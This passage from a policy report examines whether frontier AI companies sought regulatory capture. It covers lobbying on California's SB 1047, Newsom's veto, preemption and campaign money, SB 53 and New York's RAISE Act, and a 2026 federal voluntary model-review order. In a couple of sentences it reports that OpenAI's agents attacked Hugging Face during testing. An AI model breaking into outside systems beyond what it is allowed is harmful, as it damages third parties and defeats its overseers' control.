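| Before any harm occurs, punish only dishonesty, failure to have or follow a plan, and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly done, though the attorney general could still seek court orders | Lighter |
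| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding its liability for a catastrophe | Done | Heavier if its plan is poor |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud companies | Not done | Little direct effect |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not done | Lighter |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Not done | Lighter |

Most of these requests would have reduced the burden on Anthropic, though some are also reasonable on their merits. Its staff had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product, so a new state agency might well have made mistakes. The whistleblower request is harder to defend. Anthropic wanted to exclude contractors and limit protection to complaints about a company's safety plan, at a time when OpenAI's employees were complaining that their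 contracts kept them quiet.

Anthropic also wanted to remove a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which it said had nothing to do with catastrophe. That was true, but the section dealt with how the largest companies treat their customers. Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic, sell computing power, so the pricing section and the checks on cloud customers would both have applied to them. A critic who suspects self-interest would find stronger evidence in these two requests than in Anthropic's support for safety plans.

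However, there is little sign that Anthropic wanted to burden smaller rivals. It proposed letting a state agency raise the threshold over time, which could only reduce the number of companies covered. It also welcomed the fact that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" and largely exempt smaller ones. OpenAI did not ask to extend the duties to start-ups either, though one would expect it to if it wanted to use regulation to keep out new competitors.

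The former congressional staffer in Wei's study had suggested another motive, that a company may want the law to require what it already does. Anthropic wrote that the bill's protocols were broadly similar to its own policy and to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some other developers had no such policy and would have had to catch up. But if matching existing practice had been enough to win support, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed the bill too. The important difference between the bill and the voluntary policies was probably liability, because under SB 1047 a court might have made a company pay for breaking a promise that would otherwise only have embarrassed it.

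Anthropic accepted that liability and proposed part of it. The argument over evaluations had suggested testing whether a company that calls the science immature would accept disclosure and liability in the meantime, and Anthropic passed that test. This is reasonably good evidence that its concern was sincere, though it was promising to support a bill that it would largely have rewritten.

### Newsom's veto

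The legislature both strengthened and weakened the bill during the summer. In an analysis, a California State Assembly committee proposed adding third-party audits from 2028 and removing an exemption. The appropriations committee later removed the new division in August. Members of Congress from California had asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the Assembly for its improvements but still found substantial problems with the underlying design.

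The bill passed, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used the model for risky work or sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

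The companies got the veto they wanted, but Newsom did not adopt all their arguments. He directly rejected OpenAI's position, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. His concern about how people use a model is closer to Andreessen Horowitz's argument. His first objection supports a wider bill, so it is a strange reason to have no bill. It also applies to the high thresholds that protected start-ups.

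Governor Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he may have worried about losing them. The Los Angeles Times reported his decision under the headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The timing and the result make it plausible that lobbying caused the veto. Whether that amounts to capture depends on how much good the bill would have done, and honest experts disagreed about that.

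### Preemption and campaign money

After the veto, the industry turned to preventing other states from passing similar laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that clause. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot override a state law by itself.

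Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in the New York Times in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and proposed a national transparency standard. Anthropic and OpenAI both said national rules would be better than state ones, but Amodei disagreed with OpenAI about what should happen until Congress passed some. Anthropic had already written in its August 2024 letter that it feared Congress would not act in time.

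There is a good argument that preemption helps small companies. If complying with each state's law costs $1 million whatever a company's size, complying with ten states' laws costs $10 million. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning $100 million but 0.1 per cent for one earning $10 billion. A single national rule would therefore save the smaller company much more in proportion to its revenue.

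But a national rule can also serve established companies by replacing stricter state laws. Suppose Congress required developers to publish a safety policy and cancelled a state law that made them liable for disasters. The leading companies would do almost nothing new and would escape that liability, but they could truthfully say they had supported regulation. A national minimum that states could exceed would not have this effect, so a good test of a company's intentions is whether it would accept one.

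Ball proposes a similar but more demanding bargain. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a higher standard of care, and in return those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Joining would be voluntary, and several certifiers would compete. The protection would be worth most to the companies with the most customers. A start-up would gain less but might still feel obliged to join, because customers could come to expect a certificate.

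In December 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would use campaign money to support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted to hold technology back. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The United States also had 120 per cent more lobbyists working on AI in 2023 than the year before, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

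In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political committee with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation was not quite a decision by OpenAI, though an elected official might reasonably treat it as one. The committee favoured a national framework over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's bill on frontier models. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

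Two years after Andreessen accused AI executives of seeking a cartel, his firm and OpenAI's president were funding the same campaign. If OpenAI had still wanted rules to keep start-ups out, a start-up investor would have been a very unlikely ally. The alliance makes more sense if both wanted fewer rules. Ball's view that technology companies have rarely sought protection through regulation fits this record well if "protection" means protection from competitors, though the companies have openly sought protection from state legislatures.

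### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

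Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He added that Anthropic preferred a national standard, and that the California transparency law it had supported that year exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption is the strongest part of the reply, because a law that exempts nearly all newcomers would do little to keep them out. Clark had also opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like picking winners, which fits poorly with a plan to use regulation against competitors. The point about customers is weaker because, although Anthropic sells to start-ups that build products on its models, a start-up that trained a competing model would be a rival.

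Sacks could still argue that a threshold might fall later, or that fear of AI helps a company known for safety win customers. Anthropic probably does gain from that reputation, but a commercial benefit from being trusted isn't regulatory capture. Its support for the law is weak evidence of sincerity, because the law placed little burden on the company. Its opposition to preemption is stronger evidence, because it spent $20 million opposing the administration's side when it could have kept quiet and benefited from any relief the other companies won.

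### September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Two months earlier its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company may have learned from the attack, or it may have expected regulation to follow and wanted to influence it. Its request resembles the one Altman made in 2023, and the same doubt applies until there is a bill. OpenAI had preferred national rules to state ones throughout the fight over SB 1047, so the important details will be the penalties and whether states could pass stricter rules.

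Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Axios reported that Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

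Evaluators with access to a company's work would burden only the companies that admit them. Coordinating the pace of progress is much closer to the cartel that Andreessen described in 2023, because competitors who agree to slow down together can keep their positions and save money. Ball points out that even sharing safety information directly could break American antitrust law, and suggests using a government or private body as an intermediary. An agreement that slowed only the leading companies would give Meta and the Chinese developers time to catch up, while one that slowed everyone would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead for longer.

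## Did any government end up licensing frontier developers?

By the end of 2026, the European Union, California and New York had enacted binding rules for frontier developers, but none required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. The American federal government had created only a voluntary review of up to 30 days. But in June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, so although no law requires its approval, American developers may need the government's goodwill to release their most capable models.

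### The laws that passed

The EU's AI Act came first. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315. The table compares the European act with the California and New York statutes.

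| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP for the heavier duties | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same as California's |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state |
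| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is exempt | Open-source models below the threshold, from some duties | Smaller companies, from most duties | Smaller companies, from most duties |
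| Companies | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral sought lighter duties | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted European or federal commitments to count as compliance | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version; Leading the Future campaigned against its sponsor |

The two state laws mostly require companies to do what the leading developers already did. A company writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan. This makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable, but each company still decides how much to promise. SB 1047 might have made developers pay for a catastrophe, but neither of these laws does. SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Anthropic had asked for the 15-day limit in 2024 without success.

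A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of about $14 million for a first violation involving a $139 million training run.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It forbade large developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The ban would not have been a licence, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and defended their judgement in court afterwards. Still, the bill was weakened, as corrosive capture predicts. The change also had a respectable justification, since matching California's law spares companies from following two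 sets of rules.

Two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, reportedly had the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. It closely resembled the bargain Ball had proposed. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a state register of AI auditors. A company might support such bills because it wants competent auditors or because it prefers certification to liability, so the two companies' support is weak evidence of their motives.

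China has come closer to a licensing system. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's approval before they launch. But unlike the proposals from Altman and the white paper, the measures are largely about controlling content, and they can apply to a modest chatbot as well as to a frontier model.

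### Regulating developers instead of models

SB 53's $500 million revenue test addresses much of the worry about small entrants. Once the price of computing has halved twice, a developer can reach a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP by spending only $35 million on a training run. That developer would still have a few duties under SB 53, such as publishing basic information about a new model, but most of the law would not apply unless its revenue also exceeded $500 million. For a company just above that level, a $20 million compliance programme would take 4 per cent of revenue, and publishing a safety plan should cost much less.

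Nearly three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a bigger change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They wanted frontier rules to apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they were training. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the relevant research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, though they offered the figure only as an illustration.

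Their main reason was that training computation had become a poorer guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less computing power than SB 1047's threshold. A law that counts only training operations would ignore the computing power a model uses when it answers.

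Training computation is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes the operations used to generate artificial training data, those in a run that failed and had to start again, and, if a model goes on learning after release, all its later operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought lawmakers could settle such questions but might do so differently in each state, so that the same model would fall under one state's law and not another's. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to investigate how the companies had counted.

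A capability threshold, which Altman had preferred in 2023, would instead give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

Some dangers also don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also asked why hundreds of small models working together should be less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train. A year later, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. A rule about how a developer conducts its tests would have been more relevant to that attack than one about what it may release.

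They compared AI companies to banks. A bank's failures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a drug doesn't usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Widely used AI systems, like banks, need constant monitoring. A developer could therefore report its discoveries at regular intervals, and any major decisions in between, and nobody would have to settle when an updated model counts as a new one. Guha and colleagues had seen that question as a serious obstacle to licensing.

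The choice of trigger matters most for a company that has plenty of money but no sales. Each imaginary developer in the table below has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | Compute threshold alone | SB 53's main duties | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: $10 billion revenue, $5 billion AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New company: no revenue, $1.5 billion AI research | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
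| Small company: $20 million revenue, $50 million AI research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

The new company in the second row could train a model as dangerous as the leader's, but SB 53 would mostly not regulate it until it had customers. A spending test would be better for safety in that case and would still protect the small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discussed combining a compute threshold with a spending test, and thought that a law triggered partly by a model could be a sensible intermediate step.

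A large company might try to escape a spending test by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. If dangerous models become cheap enough for many people to build, they argued, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be sufficient, and they admitted they had no very good answer for the rest.

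Regulating companies doesn't rule out licensing them. The duties the paper considers range from publishing information to operating licences and continuous inspections like those for nuclear power stations. The paper takes no position on how strict the rules should be, only on which companies they should cover. A government could use the same $1 billion test to decide which companies need a licence.

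### The executive order of June 2026

The push in Washington to review new models began with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company decided in April 2026 not to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May the White House was briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to examine new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to get defensive tools to the people who needed them and partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

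The second motive, supporting a light rule because it may prevent a stricter one, also appears in a proposal for voluntary testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) suggested that sharing models with the government's testing centre would help companies avoid a public backlash and perhaps more onerous requirements.

Even so, the order nearly failed. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. He purportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared voluntary review could become de facto licensing and slow American companies down. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked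 for mandatory testing.

Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June, which allowed the government 30 days with a model. The draft had allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, the review has several stages:

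1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials and using classified tests of what the model can do in cyberattacks.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

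The order leaves out most of what makes a licence effective. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) points out that it contains no penalty for a company that does not take part and gives officials no power to delay or block a release. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Its benchmark is narrower than the white paper's proposals because it measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify.

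Thirty days is also far less than the ten-month review in the earlier example. A company that kept 10,000 chips idle for 30 days, at $2 an hour each, would pay $14.4 million, about a tenth of the cost of a $139 million training run. Ninety days would have cost $43.2 million. But the total delay may be longer than 30 days, because the public release normally comes after the trusted partners have had access, as Hayes and colleagues explain.

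### What happened to the models

The government intervened in several releases before it had finished designing the review. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create the framework, and all the cases below came before that date.

| Model | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed export controls in June | Anthropic shut the models down, then brought back Fable 5 with more safeguards |
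| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Worked with OpenAI before release and reportedly asked for a delay | OpenAI released it on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | Google disclosed the early access on 21 July |

The Anthropic case was by far the most serious. Londoño (2026) explains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could enforce this only by shutting the models down for everyone. Another private company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to have the controls lifted. The version that returned had limited capabilities and switched more often to a weaker model.

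Anthropic also said it had tested the models with government officials and received assurances that they were safe. According to Londoño, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation. Officials may have had good reasons they could not publish, but neither Anthropic's competitors nor the public could learn what had made the model too dangerous in June or safe enough a few weeks later.

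Export controls are a separate legal power, so the order's statement about licensing did not protect Anthropic. They let the government stop a release without a licensing law, and it used them on a company that had already cooperated.

### Rules that outsiders could not read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was ready, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Some companies had received a draft earlier and sent back changes. Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final version, so they had to rely largely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

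Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the main terms in August, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who has used it, and even the company's staff have limited access.

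The framework exempts open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Many companies with less advanced models also appeared likely to fall outside it. So the direct burden falls mainly on the leading closed developers, the opposite of what a company hoping to slow down its smaller rivals would want.

Smaller companies nonetheless complained. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Developers of open models were unsure whether they could submit a model for review if they wanted to. Others thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Either effect is possible, and which matters more depends on how much customers care about the review.

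Secrecy makes the problem worse for a company close to the threshold. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, because it would not know the terms. OpenAI can at least plan its releases around a review it helped shape.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. They warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies might enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards,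 requirements and structure.

The White House has given no clear reason for keeping the whole framework private. The order requires the cyber benchmark to be classified, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. The Next Web reported that the framework is not classified. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) raised two possible explanations, national security and a wish to avoid advice from outside researchers, but could not confirm either. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

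*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) gives a sensible answer to the security argument for secrecy. Londoño accepts that officials should hide details that could help someone plan a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. If outsiders can't check the process, people who distrust the government may suspect favouritism whenever it approves a model and political revenge whenever it objects to one.

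### Is voluntary review a licence in disguise?

Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes this kind of regulation. He argues that the White House has created "a licensing system in disguise" that is worse than a Food and Drug Administration for AI, which he does not want either. The FDA has to give technical reasons for its decisions, Congress oversees it, and a company can appeal. The White House can threaten an AI company with export controls, or declare it a risk to the government's supply chain, without any of those protections.

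He is right that a company can lose the ability to sell a model without any licensing law. But the Fable case is poor evidence for his conclusion that companies which refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic says it had taken the tests. The case suggests that cooperation offers little protection, which may be an even bigger problem for developers. Under a real licensing regime, an approved company would have a license it could rely on in court.

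No company is known to have declined review and suffered for it, which would show that review has become compulsory in practice. Hayes and colleagues describe gentler pressures that might have the same effect. The federal government buys a lot of AI, and conditions that begin as voluntary often end up in its contracts.

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended voluntary review before Trump signed the order. Frazier was partly defending his own idea, since he had already proposed something similar with Ball. They conceded that companies that take part will ship later than those that don't, and that the testing centre might not cope when developers release six models in three months. They also thought that letting officials help choose the trusted partners would give the government a way to pick winners. They judged these drawbacks acceptable because the alternative was government access through back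 channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the White House would respond to a dangerous model with whatever it could put together quickly under political pressure. The export controls came within weeks of their article and looked much like that, even though the president had by then signed the order they wanted. A voluntary process may reduce improvisation once everybody knows how it works, but it cannot stop a president from using his other powers.

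Critics also revived the entry-barrier argument. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published in May, Lyons (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a start-up could. He wanted companies to test their own models and courts to hold them responsible for any harm. His argument was about mandatory vetting and applies less to a voluntary framework that leaves out most small developers.

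The early access for trusted partners could also affect competition among the companies that use the models. If one bank can use a new model to find flaws in its software a month before its rivals can, the government has helped it, whichever company built the model. Hayes and colleagues note that developers already gave early access to selected customers before the order. Officials now have a say in the choice, and the criteria are unknown.

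### Who tests the models?

The order gave the most important decision to the NSA, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had much of the practical experience. CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, complained that this was not independent testing. The centre depended on voluntary agreements and described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. At the time, the White House was also considering a working group where executives would help design the review of their own models.

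Hatheway argued that few people outside the companies could do the work. Nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power was privately owned, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went straight into the private sector. She proposed a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, that would publish their methods and results. Even METR, which she praised, receives computing credits from the companies whose models it tests.

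By the autumn, critics worried that a government tester could be too close to the companies or to the president. Administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had been one of the few official sources of public test results, such as its evaluation of GLM-5.2.

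In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described a centre with no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

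OpenAI had asked for more money and support for the centre, which doesn't fit the simple view that companies want to underfund their regulator. It may have wanted a credible federal tester so that states would leave it alone, or it may have wanted better tests. But money alone would not make the centre independent. It would also need to be able to publish embarrassing results without permission from the company or the White House.

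### The accord and the bill

The next federal step left even more of the work to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

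Each company promised controls to stop its models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they should not reach, and an internal team to make sure those controls work. An outside auditor would check both, and an independent committee of the company's board would review the audits and see that the company fixed any faults. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism.

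The companies' promises became slightly more definite after a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting on its compliance by the January date.

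An outside auditor is some improvement on a company checking itself, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. AP noted that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. New York City's experience with audits of hiring software also suggests that an audit means little until somebody has decided what it should measure. If each company sets its own standards, its auditor can only check whether it met them.

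The administration has also adopted some of the critics' language about capture. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". At the same time, he was investigating several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. He applies existing law instead of writing new rules, much as Dickinson recommended. He is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced in October to coordinate federal policy.

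Some members of Congress want a system much closer to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. A company generally could not deploy the model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations.

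This would be approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because the government could require tests and use the results to delay a release. But a company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency could not delay a release indefinitely. At the assumed price of $2 an hour, 10,000 idle chips would cost $28.8 million over the full 60 days, compared with $146 million over ten months. The bill was in committee in mid-November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

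A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would give the job to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that AI oversight should be where people can see and question it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Nolan.

### How much of a licence exists?

The parts of a licensing system now exist in different places, but no Western government described here has put them together.

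| Part of a licensing system | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| A developer must identify itself to the authorities | European Union, New York |
| A developer must test for serious risks | European Union; California and New York require developers to follow their own published safety plans |
| Government staff can test a model before release | United States, if the developer agrees |
| The government can take a model off the market | European Union; United States, through export controls |
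| A developer needs consent before release | None of these, though the American AI Security Act would come close |

The European act comes closest to the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues listed as the option short of licensing. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw the model. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing it.

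There is no good evidence yet that any of these measures has kept a company out of the market. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the RAISE Act has not taken effect, and the federal framework dates only from August. A company can need longer than that to raise the money for a frontier model, buy the computing power and train it. Anthropic, one of the leaders, has suffered the clearest commercial damage so far, and its rivals may have gained customers while Fable 5 was unavailable.

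New companies are still starting up. In August four senior Google researchers left to found Discovery Loop, which will use AI to automate scientific experiments. Nolan reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in the start-up and is providing its computing power for at least the first year. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that newcomers may depend on established firms for computing power even where no licence is required.

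Better evidence could come from how companies behave near the new thresholds. If the state laws are a serious burden, some developers might sell themselves to a larger company as their revenue approaches $500 million, as Gans predicted they would under a licence. Some might also publish their weights if the federal review is a serious burden, because the framework covers only closed models. It would be hard to tell whether the rules or ordinary business reasons led to either choice, but a researcher could at least compare these companies with others far from the thresholds.

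## Did lawmakers neglect present harms after 2023?

American states passed 67 laws on deepfakes in 2025, but only three broad laws on frontier models in 2025 and 2026 combined. By that count, lawmakers did not neglect present harms, but broader protections fared worse. The European Union postponed its rules for AI used in hiring, education and credit, and Colorado repealed its law against discrimination by AI before it took effect. Supporters of these changes cited costs, innovation and missing standards. Business opposition and ordinary delay explain the changes better than distraction does, though distraction would be hard to detect even if it occurred.

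### What the states passed

Most American law on AI comes from the states. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, counts fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 99 laws in 2024. Bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). By March 2026, the conference was tracking more than 800 AI bills for the new session, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

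ChatGPT's arrival is the obvious reason for this growth, so the growth doesn't show that the extinction warnings helped. But it is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest in ordinary uses of AI.

Bills about the government's own use of AI were the most common kind in 2025, followed by consumer protection bills, with 113, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later*. Few of the bills on government use became law, but one in New York requires state agencies to disclose their AI tools and bars them from using AI to displace workers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills that would have affected industry in 2025. Nine bills on particular uses of AI had passed a legislature by the time of the report, and health was a common subject.

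*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts the laws that states enacted up to 1 July 2026. The table combines some of its figures with MultiState's.

| Subject | Period | State laws enacted | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 2025 | 67 | MultiState |
| Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner | First half of 2026 | 14 | Brennen |
| AI used by health insurers | First half of 2026 | At least 6 | Brennen |
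| Frontier models | 2025 | 2 | Brennen |

Illinois added the third frontier law in 2026, and Connecticut passed a narrow provision protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers.

Counting laws gives each one equal weight, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. A state that extends an existing offence to cover AI-generated images has passed one AI law. Colorado passed one when it made employers and insurers responsible for preventing discrimination by their software, and another when it repealed most of those duties. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict computing, is also an AI law.

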